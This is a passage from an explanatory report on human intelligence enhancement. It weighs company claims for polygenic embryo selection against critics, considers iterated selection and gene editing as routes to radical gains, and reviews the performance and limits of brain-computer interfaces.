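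Companies now report much better scores. Nucleus Genomics launched a set called Vitruvian in September 2026. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that, by the company's account, its intelligence score explains about 19% of the variation in underlying ability, as measured in siblings. Since the 7.5-point spread assumes that genes account for 50% of the variation, the score captures 19/50, or 38%, of the genetic part. Accuracy is the square root of that, about 0.62:

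1.54 × 7.5 × 0.62 ≈ 7 points

The company's white paper also gives a gain of about 7 points for choosing the best of ten embryos and about 5 for the best of five. But Nucleus advertised 14 points, which is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. The statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev had already objected to this kind of comparison in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, because it doesn't match any choice parents face.

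Its competitor Herasight also screens for height and longevity, as Stein reports in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026). Herasight tested its intelligence score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health study. The score's correlation with results on a reasoning test was 0.41 when the company ignored family ties and 0.36 when it compared siblings. Squaring the sibling correlation shows that the score accounts for about 13% of the variation in results between siblings.

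That test has only 13 questions and takes a few minutes, so luck affects its results a lot. Herasight corrected for this, which raised the sibling correlation to 0.46, equivalent to explaining about 21% of the variation in underlying ability. Nucleus makes a similar correction.

| Score | Share of variation explained | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research score used by Karavani and colleagues | 4.3% | 2.6 | 3.4 |
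| Herasight, uncorrected | 13% | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Gusev's ceiling for scores of this kind | 14% | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Nucleus, corrected | 19% | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Herasight, corrected | 21% | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Perfect predictor | 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 |

The gains in the table come from the formula, so they differ slightly from some published simulations.

### What the dispute is about

Gusev's ceiling comes from a large study of siblings, which estimated how much of the variation in IQ any score built from common variants could explain. Most of the companies' apparent excess over this ceiling comes from the correction for test noise. Before the correction, Herasight's score is just under the ceiling, and correcting the ceiling in the same way would raise it too.

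The correction seems reasonable for this purpose because choosing an embryo affects the child's ability, not its luck on a short quiz. The correction assumes that the quiz measures general intelligence and that the rest of the result is noise. Without it, the gain from ten embryos falls only from about 7 points to about 6, so critics and companies disagree less about the numbers than their language suggests.

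They differ more on whether such a gain is worth having. Gusev calls selection for cognitive traits "not very effective" and notes that a person who retakes an IQ test after a month scores on average 8 points higher or lower. This comparison understates the value of selection a little, because those swings cancel out over many tests and a genetic difference would not. Gusev also doubts that choosing for IQ would improve the rest of a child's life. Herasight's sibling data partly address this doubt, implying that the top-scoring embryo of ten would on average get about 0.17 standard deviations more education and have about 0.11 standard deviations more family income than its average sibling. Herasight found no significant link between the score and happiness or job satisfaction.

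Outsiders cannot fully check any of this. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* warns that customers can hardly judge a score unless companies validate it properly and disclose their methods openly. Yet Herasight keeps the weights of its own intelligence score secret as commercial property, so nobody else can confirm how accurate it is. In September 2026, the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately determine which embryo will be the smartest. The decision came a week before the Vitruvian launch and concerned Nucleus's existing IVF service. Nucleus said it would appeal.

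Selecting embryos by genetic score can produce a real average gain and still usually miss the best embryo. Karavani and colleagues showed this with a height score that explained about 24% of the variation, more than intelligence scores explain today. They treated the grown siblings in each of 28 large families as if they had been a batch of embryos. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only 7 families and was shorter than the siblings' average in 5. The average gain across all the families was still close to what the theory predicted.

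### From the average to a particular couple

The formula assumes that a couple has n healthy embryos and that the chosen one will certainly become a baby. In practice, couples often lose embryos. About 35% of embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes when the woman is 35, and about 60% when she is 40. Others don't survive freezing, fail to implant or miscarry. A couple left with only one usable embryo gains nothing from its score.

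Branwen modeled these losses with data from two groups of IVF patients. Selecting among ten ideal embryos with a 2016 score would have gained about 3 points, but in his model the gain was only 0.39 points for one group and 0.68 for the other. Because the gain is proportional to the score's accuracy, scaling these results up to a score like Nucleus's gives roughly 1 to 1.6 points. Young couples who produce many embryos would gain more.

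Even a successful choice leaves the child's IQ very uncertain. Karavani and colleagues considered an example with average parents, ten embryos and a score that explains 15% of the variation. The child's expected IQ is 106, but the 95% range runs from about 88 to 125, and the child has about a one-in-four chance of being below average. The calculation favors selection by assuming that the score and the parents' IQs together capture all genetic influences on IQ.

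Couples without European ancestry can expect a smaller gain. Association studies have mostly used people of European descent, and the variants in a score are often only markers for nearby variants that affect intelligence. How closely the two are linked differs between populations. In a sample of American children, Herasight's score kept 89% of its strength among Hispanic children, 66% among African Americans and 59% among East Asians, although the last group had only 136 children. If the same losses apply between siblings, the 7.4 points from ten embryos would fall to about 4.9 for African American couples and 4.4 for East Asian couples.

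Parents also care about other traits, such as the risk of cancer and diabetes. Karavani and colleagues show that when parents give equal weight to several unrelated traits, the gain in each is divided by the square root of the number of traits. With four traits, a 7-point gain in IQ becomes 3.5. In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Jonathan Anomaly discusses why most parents don't simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ.

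Genetic variants associated with higher IQ are on average also associated with autism and, more weakly, with anorexia, so Karavani and colleagues warn that selecting for IQ would raise the risk of both. Herasight looked for such side effects in several thousand American children and found no increase in autistic traits among those with high scores. This evidence is reassuring but limited, because the children were only nine or ten and the study did not compare siblings. Selecting on a score for years of education, which some researchers use as a stand-in for intelligence, looks riskier. Gusev calculates that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos on such a score could make bipolar disorder about 1.4 times as likely.

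### Law and public attitudes

Laws on embryo selection differ widely between countries. In 2019, according to Karavani and colleagues, much of Europe allowed embryo testing only when there was a high risk of a serious medical condition. Britain had an official list of diseases for which testing was permitted, and China and Israel did not allow selection for traits. The United States did not regulate the uses of embryo testing, and the companies that sell trait selection have developed there. *The new frontier in assisted reproduction* draws a similar contrast between Germany's cautious laws and the American market.

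American doctors' organizations are more cautious than American law. In December 2025, committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that polygenic screening is unproven and that clinics should not use it yet. In *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, Ishii (2026) wants policymakers to consider banning it, perhaps with a later exception for serious diseases that strike late in life. He expects its use to spread anyway, because parents want the traits on offer.

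In 2004, only 28% of Americans approved of selecting embryos for strength or intelligence. Live Science, which argues for tighter regulation, acknowledges that many prospective parents have since said in surveys that they are interested. Critics worry about how this interest will affect families. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) accuses companies such as Herasight of pressing parents to enter their children in a competition before birth.

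Cost and discomfort may limit demand for embryo selection more than opinion does. Nucleus charged $5,999 for an earlier version of its embryo service, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. IVF itself is also expensive and physically hard on the woman. Branwen doubts that more than about 10% of Americans would ever use embryo selection.

### Significant but probably not drastic

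Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection on its own could have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over the following 50 years. They assumed a perfect predictor when estimating the gains. Today's predictors are weaker, which strengthens their conclusion that the effects would likely not be drastic.

The gain for one child is far from radical. Selection would raise a child's expected IQ from 100 to about 107, higher than roughly 68% of people. This gain is about as large as the loss a young child suffers from iodine deficiency, though selection could also help children with no deficiency. A perfect predictor and 1,000 embryos would raise the expected IQ to 124, which about one person in 19 already exceeds. Even a couple whose children would average 150 could expect only 174 from the best of 1,000 embryos, some 20 points below the likely score of the most intelligent person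 alive.

From an average of 100, an embryo would have to be 12.7 sibling standard deviations above the mean to reach that score of 195. Nobody can know whether the bell curve holds that far out, but if it did, a couple would need more than 10³⁶ embryos to expect one. Single-round selection therefore meets none of Bostrom's tests, nor does it meet Agar's definition of radical enhancement or Benson-Tilsen's standard for strong amplification.

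The effect on a whole society could still be noticeable. A gain of seven points for 10% of the population, Branwen's upper limit, nearly matches Benson-Tilsen's example of a weak method, in which IQs of 160 or more become about 1.6 times as common. IVF losses would make the real increase smaller.

Shulman and Bostrom expected large effects only from selection repeated over several generations, either by waiting for children to grow up or, if laboratories learned to make eggs and sperm from stem cells, without that wait. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit where Shulman had been a research fellow, took the same view. Its *New Paper* (2013) suggested that repeated selection might be the only method of amplifying human intelligence, apart from whole brain emulation, powerful enough to change how well humanity handles advanced AI.

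## Repeated selection and gene editing: when genetic change becomes radical

Iterated embryo selection is a proposal to breed several generations of embryos in the laboratory, choosing the best of each, before any child is born. It could raise intelligence much more than a single round of selection because each round starts from the average that the last one reached. With a perfect predictor, choosing the best of 1,000 embryos once would gain about 24 IQ points, while three rounds of choosing the best of ten would gain about 35 and need only 70 embryos.

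Two other genetic proposals could, in theory, have similarly large effects. One is to edit many variants in a single embryo. The other, which Bostrom calls "spell-checking", is to remove the rare harmful mutations that everybody carries.

### The cycle

Carl Shulman first described the scheme in its present form in 2009, according to *iterated embryo selection*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. Animal geneticists had suggested similar schemes by the late 1990s. Shulman and Bostrom developed the idea in their 2014 paper, and *Choose the best of your virtual children* quotes their four steps:

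1. Test a number of embryos and select those with the best genetic scores.
2. Take stem cells from the selected embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, which should take six months or less.
3. Combine the new eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until large genetic changes have built up.

Eleven rounds at six months each would take five and a half years, compared with 275 years for eleven ordinary human generations of 25 years each.

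The philosopher Robert Sparrow called the same cycle "in vitro eugenics". His abstract, reproduced in *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, also mentions a more modest use, studying how genetic disorders are inherited.

### How many rounds it would take

Bostrom's 2009 line for a posthuman society sits near an IQ of 225, or 125 points above the average. If each round of choosing the best of ten adds 11.5 points, the number of rounds is

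125 ÷ 11.5 ≈ 10.9

so eleven rounds would be enough. That assumes a perfect predictor. The scores that companies sold in 2026 would gain about 7.1 points from ten embryos, by the companies' own corrected figures.

| Target IQ | Rounds with a perfect predictor | Rounds at 7.1 points each |
|---|---|---|
| 195, the likely top of the present human range | 9 | 14 |
| 205, Benson-Tilsen's strong amplification | 10 | 15 |
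| 225, Bostrom's 2009 line | 11 | 18 |

A weak predictor matters much less here than in an ordinary fertility clinic, because a laboratory could make up for it with a few more years of work, as long as the predictor did not become less accurate.

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that five rounds of choosing the best of ten would add less than 65 points, and ten rounds less than 130. They say diminishing returns would keep the real gains below these limits. The limits are also slightly high, because they allow 13 points a round instead of 11.5. Even at the upper limit, ten rounds could only just reach the 2009 line.

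Inbreeding is one cause of diminishing returns. A laboratory that started with a single couple would have to cross brothers with sisters in the second round. Siblings share much of their DNA, so their offspring vary less, which leaves less to select from. The offspring are also more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful recessive variant, which does damage only when both copies are present. Shulman and Bostrom therefore want either a large supply of donors at the start or much of the selection devoted to removing harmful variants. Avoiding crosses between relatives altogether would double the number of donors needed with each round, so eleven rounds would take 2¹¹, or 2,048, donors and about 20,000 embryos. A real program would presumably accept some inbreeding and use far fewer.

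Selection could also use up the helpful variants, since a line that already carries two copies of one has nothing more to gain from it. For intelligence this effect should be small. Suppose that N variants affect IQ equally, that each has a frequency of 50% in the population, and that together they produce the genetic variance of 112.5 behind the 11.5-point figure. Each copy then adds 15/√N points, and a person with two copies of every helpful variant would score 15 × √N points above the average. With 10,000 variants that is 1,500 points. A rise of 125 points would cover only a twelfth of that range and would reduce the genetic variance by less than 1%.

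An IQ of 1,600 isn't credible, but the calculation shows why supporters think genetic changes could raise intelligence so much. Everyone alive has a nearly even mixture of helpful and unhelpful variants, and even the cleverest person's mixture is only slightly better than other people's.

The predictor could also become less accurate. Livestock breeders who select by DNA keep measuring new animals and updating their scores, because otherwise accuracy tends to fall over the generations. A laboratory breeding embryos couldn't do this, because it would have no grown offspring to measure.

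With 2,048 donors, each would contribute less than 0.05% of the child's DNA on average. Shulman and Bostrom note that such children would be less related to their parents and more related to one another, which could put parents off. A couple could keep half of the genetic tie by combining an egg from the laboratory line with the father's sperm, but the child would then inherit only half of the line's advantage, about 62 of 125 points. But one program could supply many families, which would spread its high fixed cost over many children.

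### Many small edits

Editing changes an embryo's DNA directly. *Embryo editing for intelligence*, a set of draft notes from 2016 now marked obsolete, compares it with selection. Each edit adds its full effect, whereas selecting from a larger batch of embryos brings diminishing gains in the expected best one. A failed pregnancy is less of a setback with editing, because the next embryo can receive the same edits. Editing can also introduce rare variants that neither parent carries, such as one found in people who sleep about two hours less than others, with no known harm.

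The notes cover the 30 strongest variants in a 2015 study of intelligence, each with an estimated effect of about 0.45 IQ points. An embryo will already have the better version of some of them, so the editor moves on to variants further down the list. In a simulation, 30 edits give an average gain of 13.5 points, more than using a perfect predictor to choose among ten embryos would.

That result depends on every edited variant being a cause of the difference in intelligence. But many are only markers for a nearby variant. Selection can live with this, because an embryo usually inherits the marker and the cause together. Editing the marker alone does nothing. The notes assume that about 12% of the candidates are causal, which reduces the gain from 30 edits to

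13.5 × 0.12 ≈ 1.6 points

Even that may be too high, because the variants that rank highest in a small study do so partly by luck, and their effects tend to shrink in larger studies.

A radical gain would take far more edits, because the thousands of variants beyond the strongest ones add only roughly 0.1 points each, according to the notes. At that rate, gaining 125 points would take 1,250 edits to causal variants, or more than 10,000 edits if only 12% of them changed a causal variant. Identifying the causal variants first would therefore avoid most of the edits.

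Accuracy would have to improve as well. If each edit had a 99% chance of going exactly as planned, the chance that every edit succeeded would be 74% for 30 edits, about 5% for 300 and about one in 300,000 for 1,250. A laboratory could avoid some of these failures by editing stem cells in stages, checking their DNA after each stage and keeping only the cells without errors. It would then have to turn those cells into eggs or sperm, the same step that holds back iterated selection.

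### Spell-checking

Each child is born with roughly 60 to 70 DNA copying errors that neither parent had. Most have no effect, but some are slightly harmful, and natural selection can take many generations to remove them. Geneticists call the accumulated damage mutational load. The physicist and geneticist Gregory Cochran argues that everyone has many of these hidden flaws and that their total effect on intelligence must be considerable. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Spell-checking the genome to remove burden of bad genetic mutations* (2014) quotes him but is more cautious, making the case for radical enhancement depend on whether mutational load turns out to play a "starring role".

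Spell-checking would replace each rare variant with the version most people have. An editor would not need to measure every variant's effect first, because a rare variant in an important gene is more likely to be harmful than helpful.

It is very hard to find out how much intelligence this would add. Suppose that the average person carries 500 rare variants that each lower IQ by 0.1 points. Removing them all would add 50 points. But if these variants were scattered among people at random, most people would have between about 480 and 520 of them, a difference of only a few IQ points. A study comparing people with more and fewer variants would then find very little, even if the total effect was large. The same finding would also be consistent with a small total effect, and no living person has close to zero variants to compare with.

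Correcting thousands of errors one at a time may be harder than building a genome from scratch. *Embryo editing for intelligence* puts the cost of building one at about $774 million, based on 3.1 billion DNA letters at the 2016 price of 25 cents each. The geneticist George Church has suggested that the cost could fall to $100,000 within about twenty years. According to the notes, one synthetic genome could serve many prospective parents, like the product of iterated selection.

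### Eggs and sperm from stem cells

Iterated selection needs a reliable way to turn embryonic stem cells into eggs and sperm. This works in mice. In 2016, Katsuhiko Hayashi's group in Japan grew eggs from mouse stem cells in a dish, fertilized them and obtained healthy, fertile pups, although only a few percent of the embryos survived to birth. The eggs matured among supporting cells from the ovaries of mouse fetuses. The human equivalent would be fetal tissue from abortions, so several groups are trying to make the supporting cells from stem cells too.

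Work with human cells has not come as far. In 2024, Mitinori Saitou's group in Kyoto multiplied the early precursors of human eggs and sperm in large numbers, but these still had most of their development ahead of them. In 2025, Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon instead placed skin cell nuclei in donated eggs whose own nuclei had been removed, then induced the eggs to discard half of their chromosomes. They fertilized the 82 eggs made this way, and about 9% grew for the five or six days that a clinic would normally wait before transferring an embryo. But the chromosomes had separated at random, so the embryos were not healthy. Each new egg also uses up a donated one, so the method would do little to provide the thousands of embryos that repeated selection needs.

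A healthy embryo needs both normal DNA and the right chemical marks from the egg and sperm. These marks control which genes are active, and eggs and sperm carry different ones. *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, a survey of ways to make healthy people with heavily altered genomes, calls the problem of getting these marks right "epigenomic correctness" and treats it as central to the choice of method. Iterated selection would have to get the marks right in every round, or at least in the last one, and its cells would pick up new mutations in culture.

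According to *iterated embryo selection*, the median forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, put the first birth from an egg or sperm made from stem cells at 2033. That birth would still be some way from the full cycle, which requires repeatedly making eggs and sperm from embryos that have never become people.

### Editing human embryos

The best-known form of gene editing, CRISPR-Cas9, cuts both strands of the DNA. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had used it on two embryos to make them resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born from them. He went to prison for three years. Later work on embryos showed that the cut can cause large unintended changes, including the loss of a whole chromosome.

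Base editing, a newer technique, changes one DNA letter into another without cutting both strands. Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, reports on two teams that used it on human embryos. Kathy Niakan's team at Cambridge switched off a gene called NANOG to study its role in early development. Dietrich Egli's team at Columbia edited newly fertilized eggs at one of two genes, one involved in cholesterol and the other in blood. Earlier attempts had delivered the editor as messenger RNA, which the cell uses as instructions to build the protein. Egli's team found that this harmed the embryos, so it delivered the finished protein instead, as Hurt (2026) explains in *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks*. The embryos survived much better, and the team detected no chromosome damage.

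Both teams still found mosaic embryos, with the edit in only some of their cells, and embryos with "off-target" changes elsewhere in their DNA. Mosaicism is a particular problem because the few cells a technician removes for testing may not match the rest of the embryo. Egli's team called clinical use "premature". The experiments also targeted one gene at a time.

Several companies want to bring embryo editing into clinical use. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports from one of them, Origin Genomics in New York, and names Preventive in San Francisco as a competitor. Origin tests its gene-editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos with inherited diseases. Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, says the company wants only to help people have healthy children. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, does not believe the companies and thinks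 their real business is "baby improvement".

Some supporters openly want more than health. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a 2025 meeting of about 100 people in Berkeley, where attendees showed plain interest in engineering smarter and stronger children. The Berkeley Genomics Project, which Benson-Tilsen co-founded, organized the meeting. Undark names two more companies with ambitions in embryo editing, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics. Tie co-founded Manhattan Genomics, which closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out.

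About 70 countries prohibit using edited embryos to make babies, according to Hunt. In the United States, Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering such experiments, and Tie hopes Origin's data will persuade lawmakers to change this. R. Alta Charo, a professor emerita of law and bioethics, told NPR she feared "genome-editing tourism" to countries with looser rules. Selection faces fewer legal obstacles in the United States, but a child from laboratory-made eggs and sperm would raise new questions.

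### Whether the effects keep adding up

All the calculations above assume that a variant worth 0.1 points in an average person adds just as much in someone who already has a thousand other improvements, and of their assumptions, this is the most likely to fail.

In the discussion under *SRG 4*, a reader objected that a gene's effect depends on which versions of other genes are present, and that biologists ignore this. Others replied that scores that simply add up the effects of individual genes work well. Increasing the sample from about 130,000 people to 250,000 had raised the share of height variation that a score explained from 13% to 29%, without accounting for interactions between genes. They were right that such scores would keep improving as studies grew.

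But that evidence comes from people within the present range, and a short piece of almost any smooth curve looks straight. Interactions could be too weak to notice among living people and still stop the gains beyond that range.

One can work out roughly where the known range ends. Choosing the best of ten moves a line by 1.54 standard deviations among siblings, which is about 1.09 standard deviations of the genetic differences in the whole population. The most favorable genome among 8 billion people should lie about 6.3 standard deviations above the average, so the sixth round would pass it:

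6.3 ÷ 1.09 ≈ 5.8

This holds whatever share of the differences in IQ comes from genes, because a larger share scales up both figures equally. If the share is half, the expected IQ after six rounds would be about 169. Many living people score higher than that, but partly because of upbringing and luck, and their genomes are less extreme. The genomes would therefore exceed the range found in living people well before the IQ scores did. At an expected IQ of 225, they would be nearly 12 standard deviations above average, almost twice as far as anyone alive.

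Breeding experiments show that a population can move far beyond its starting range. Researchers in Illinois have selected maize for oil content since 1896, and after about 100 generations the high-oil and low-oil lines differed by 32 standard deviations of the original population. When Canadian researchers raised a 1957 strain of meat chicken alongside a 2005 strain on the same feed, the 2005 birds weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks.

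Racehorses are a less encouraging case. Secretariat set the Kentucky Derby record in 1973, and it still stood in 2025 despite half a century of expensive breeding. Horses may have stopped improving because speed depends on many parts of the body working together at their limits. Intelligence may be more like a horse's speed than a plant's oil content, but nobody has bred any animal for general intelligence long enough to find out.

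Breeders can also see their mistakes in live animals. When fast-growing chickens developed weak legs and heart trouble, breeders could respond. Iterated selection would go through about ten generations without producing an adult to examine, so the first sign of trouble might be a sick child. A cautious program could stop after two or three rounds and wait for the children to grow up before continuing, but it would lose most of the method's speed.

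### Side effects grow with the gain

A side effect too small to notice in one round can become serious after eleven. Suppose that the genes for intelligence have a correlation of 0.2 with the genes for some unwanted trait. One round would then raise the unwanted trait by about 0.2 standard deviations. The shift needed to reach 225 would raise it by

0.2 × 11.8 ≈ 2.4 standard deviations

which would make a fairly rare condition common. A laboratory could hold a trait steady by including it in the score, and would lose some of the gain in intelligence. It could do this only for the traits it had thought of and could measure.

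Parents would also want to select for other traits. One commenter under *SRG 4* expected many to select for height, because tall people do better in careers and in the marriage market. Much of that benefit comes from being taller than other people, so it would disappear if everyone's children were taller. The commenter also worried that parents might select for political or religious outlook.

Some genetic variants predict success without making a child more intelligent, and a score for years of education is especially likely to include them. Gusev, in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, estimates that common variants explain only about 4% of the differences in schooling between siblings, compared with 14% for IQ. Repeatedly selecting embryos with an education score based on unrelated people would therefore accumulate many variants that are correlated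 with a better home but don't benefit the child.

### Why evolution has not already done it

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg offer a test for proposals like these, because attempts to improve complex evolved systems often fail or backfire. They recommend asking why, if a change would be an improvement, humans have not already evolved that way. Without a good answer, they say, one should presume that the change has a hidden drawback. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021), Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe suggest that the vague feeling that enhancement is hubris may come from a sense of this danger.

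Bostrom and Sandberg accept three main kinds of answer, which *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques* quotes in shortened form. Conditions may have changed, so that an old drawback no longer matters. People may value something that natural selection did not favor. Or evolution may have been unable to produce a change that modern tools can make.

The first answer is fairly convincing for larger or busier brains. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, which was a serious burden when food was scarce but is trivial in a rich country today. A large head also made birth more dangerous before safe cesarean sections. The second answer helps too, since natural selection favored having surviving children, and a talent for mathematics may have contributed little to that.

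Genetic spell-checking would correct all harmful mutations at once, which evolution cannot do. New mutations keep arriving, and natural selection removes the mildest ones so slowly that some are always present. There is therefore little reason to presume that spell-checking has a hidden drawback. Some reason remains, because a few rare variants are recent improvements that have not had time to spread.

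Common variants are harder to explain. Many variants that add 0.3 IQ points are present in about half of all copies of the relevant DNA, although one might expect a variant with that benefit and no drawbacks to have spread to nearly everyone by now. Either the benefit was too small for natural selection to act on consistently, or a drawback of about the same size has balanced it.

The evidence from living people favors the first explanation. Clever people tend to be healthier, and a person with an IQ of 115 is about 20% more likely to reach age 76 than a person of average intelligence. But a drawback just large enough to offset a gain of 0.3 IQ points would be almost impossible to detect in one variant. Iterated selection and mass editing would combine more than a thousand of these variants in one child, and any drawbacks would add up along with the benefits.

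## Brain-computer interfaces

Brain-computer interfaces can be implanted in adults, whereas selecting or editing embryos does nothing for people who are already alive. Most people with these implants are paralyzed and use them to speak, type or control a computer. The implants restore lost functions and do not raise intelligence, and Bostrom doubts that the technology will ever lead to superintelligence.

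### How an implant reads and writes

Neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses, or spikes, and a fine electrode can pick up the spikes of the cells around its tip. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe a system of this kind in a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. In 2023, when he was 45, surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. When he tries to talk, the system turns the attempt into text in four steps:

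1. It measures the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second and filters out the slow background waves.
2. Every 20 milliseconds, it counts the spikes at each electrode and measures the strength of the signal, which gives 512 numbers.
3. A neural network uses these numbers to estimate, every 80 milliseconds, which of the 39 sounds of American English he is attempting.
4. Language models find the most likely words in a vocabulary of 125,000.

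The network learned from his attempts to say sentences shown on a screen. It keeps training in the background because the signals drift over time.

The software decodes the commands that the brain sends to the muscles rather than thoughts, so the user has to attempt or imagine a movement. Matthew Willsey, a neurosurgeon quoted in News India Times' *She lost her voice*, explains that a brain trying to make a "p" sound produces a recognizable pattern even if no sound comes out. Cursor control works similarly, usually with imagined hand movements.

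Electrodes can also write to the brain by passing small pulses of current that make nearby neurons fire. Stimulating the area that handles touch makes the person feel something on the skin, though these sensations carry far less detail than a sentence. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) describes five people who received more than 170 million of these pulses over periods of two to ten years.

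### Results in patients

Over nearly two years, the man with ALS communicated almost 2 million words at an average of 56 words a minute, mostly at home with no researcher present, and kept a full-time job. He had managed 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse. He rated 53% of his sentences as exactly right at the first attempt and 92% as at least mostly right once he had corrected some of them. When he repeated set sentences aloud, the system decoded more than 99% of the words correctly at about 31 words a minute. When he mouthed them silently, his speed rose to 50 words a minute, but accuracy fell to 96.5%.

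Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, has reported a faster result. One participant in its speech trial reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with 5.8% of words wrong, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026). The company plans to enroll about six people in the trial and has not disclosed what kind of test produced the figure. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that the company is aiming for 140 words a minute.

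Accuracy has improved more than speed. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* lists two speech implants from 2023 that reached 62 and 78 words a minute but got about one word in four wrong.

Words per minute can also mislead when the vocabulary is small. One implant described in *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) produced 90.9 words a minute from a set of 50 phrases and 47.5 from a vocabulary of 1,024 words. Choosing one phrase out of 50 conveys at most

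log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits

however long the phrase is (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer). If the phrases average five words, the faster setting conveys at most 1.7 bits per second, while the slower one could convey up to 7.9. Jones (2026), in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, shows that ordinary accuracy scores can likewise overstate how much users can communicate, because they count only the words a system supports.

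Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second. In one test, the man with ALS had to pick the right tile from a grid of 196. Each correct choice conveys about 7.6 bits, so his rate of 2.9 bits per second equals one correct choice every 2.6 seconds. Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second in October 2026, in a post quoted by ETV Bharat (2026). Able-bodied people using a mouse average 8 to 10, according to the company's figures in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026).

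These rates depend heavily on the test. With only 36 larger tiles, the man with ALS reached 1.67 bits per second through his implant and 2.59 with an eye-tracking camera, which doesn't require brain surgery. The eye tracker was much worse on the small tiles.

### Surgery on healthy people

Bostrom's first reason for doubt is the risk to health. The longest safety record comes from BrainGate, an American research program that followed 14 people with implants for a combined 12,203 days between 2004 and 2021. Xing and colleagues' review counts 68 adverse events related to the device, six of them serious. That is one serious event for every

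12,203 ÷ 6 ≈ 2,034 days

or about five and a half years of use. About half of the 68 events were skin problems, mostly around the plug that passed through the scalp. Two people with earlier brain injuries had seizures four days after surgery, when their preventive medication was missing or interrupted. *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* adds that nobody died or suffered permanent disability because of the device.

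Implants can also stop working. In Neuralink's first patient, the threads that carry the electrodes pulled back from the brain, leaving only 10–15% of the electrodes working, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. The company has since changed its methods. It said that no participant had suffered a serious device-related event, according to NDTV Profit's *Heartfelt Breakthrough* (2026). A woman in Utrecht used a different implant at home for almost seven years, and for more than three of them it was her only way to start a conversation. Her control of it then became unreliable, although the researchers found no technical fault.

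*Brain-computer interface*, an overview for clinicians, describes how another company, Synchron, avoids opening the skull by threading its device through a vein. None of the four people in an early trial had a blocked vein after a year. But the device has only 16 electrodes, so this safer route currently provides a much cruder signal.

Surgery may become safer with practice, which could weaken the objection about its risks. For now, the same risk brings much more benefit to a patient who struggles to communicate than to a healthy person. An implant that takes a man from six words a minute to 56 helps him enormously, but a healthy person already talks about three times as fast as the implant allows.

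### Eyes, ears and the brain's own speed

Bostrom also argues that the brain's existing ways of taking in and sending out information are hard to improve on. The table compares them with implants.

| Channel | Words per minute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Silent reading | 238 | Average for English non-fiction |
| Conversation | 160 | Typical rate |
| Neuralink speech implant | 75 | One person, first week |
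| Card and colleagues' speech implant | 56 | One person, everyday use |
| Neuralink typing with imagined fingers | Up to 40 | Company's figure |
| Typing on a phone | 36 | Typical rate |
| Typing with attempted finger movements | 22 | Better of two people |

The reading rate comes from a 2019 review by the psychologist Marc Brysbaert, and the last result comes from the Scientific American article *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

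Every implant in the table carries information out of the brain, and putting information in is harder. In 2020 a team led from Baylor College of Medicine in Houston used small currents to trace letter shapes on the visual areas of blind people's brains, and the participants recognized up to 86 shapes a minute. At five letters to a word, that would be 17 words a minute, one-fourteenth of the speed of reading. By comparison, an eye sends the brain roughly 10 million bits per second through about a million nerve fibers.

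Faster input would help little if, as Bostrom thinks, the brain is already limited in other ways. If a person takes ten seconds to look up a fact and ten minutes to think about it, an implant that delivered the fact instantly would save less than 2% of the time. Perfect recall and fast arithmetic, two benefits people often expect from implants, would also help little, since anyone with a phone already has something close to both.

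The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister compared activities such as typing, speaking and playing video games, and concluded that people act on only about 10 bits per second, although their senses take in vastly more. Neuralink's record of 11.32 bits per second is close to that figure, but the electrodes may not be the limiting factor. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* reports a preclinical benchmark above 200 bits per second, from a test in which the company plays sounds to animals and tries to identify them from the recordings. That suggests that hardware can carry far more than a person can deliberately send, though hearing a sound and choosing a target are very different tasks.

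The limit of 10 bits per second applies to deliberate action, which follows a great deal of parallel processing. An implant that was part of that earlier processing might not be subject to the limit, but nobody knows how to build one, partly because of Bostrom's last objection.

### No common format

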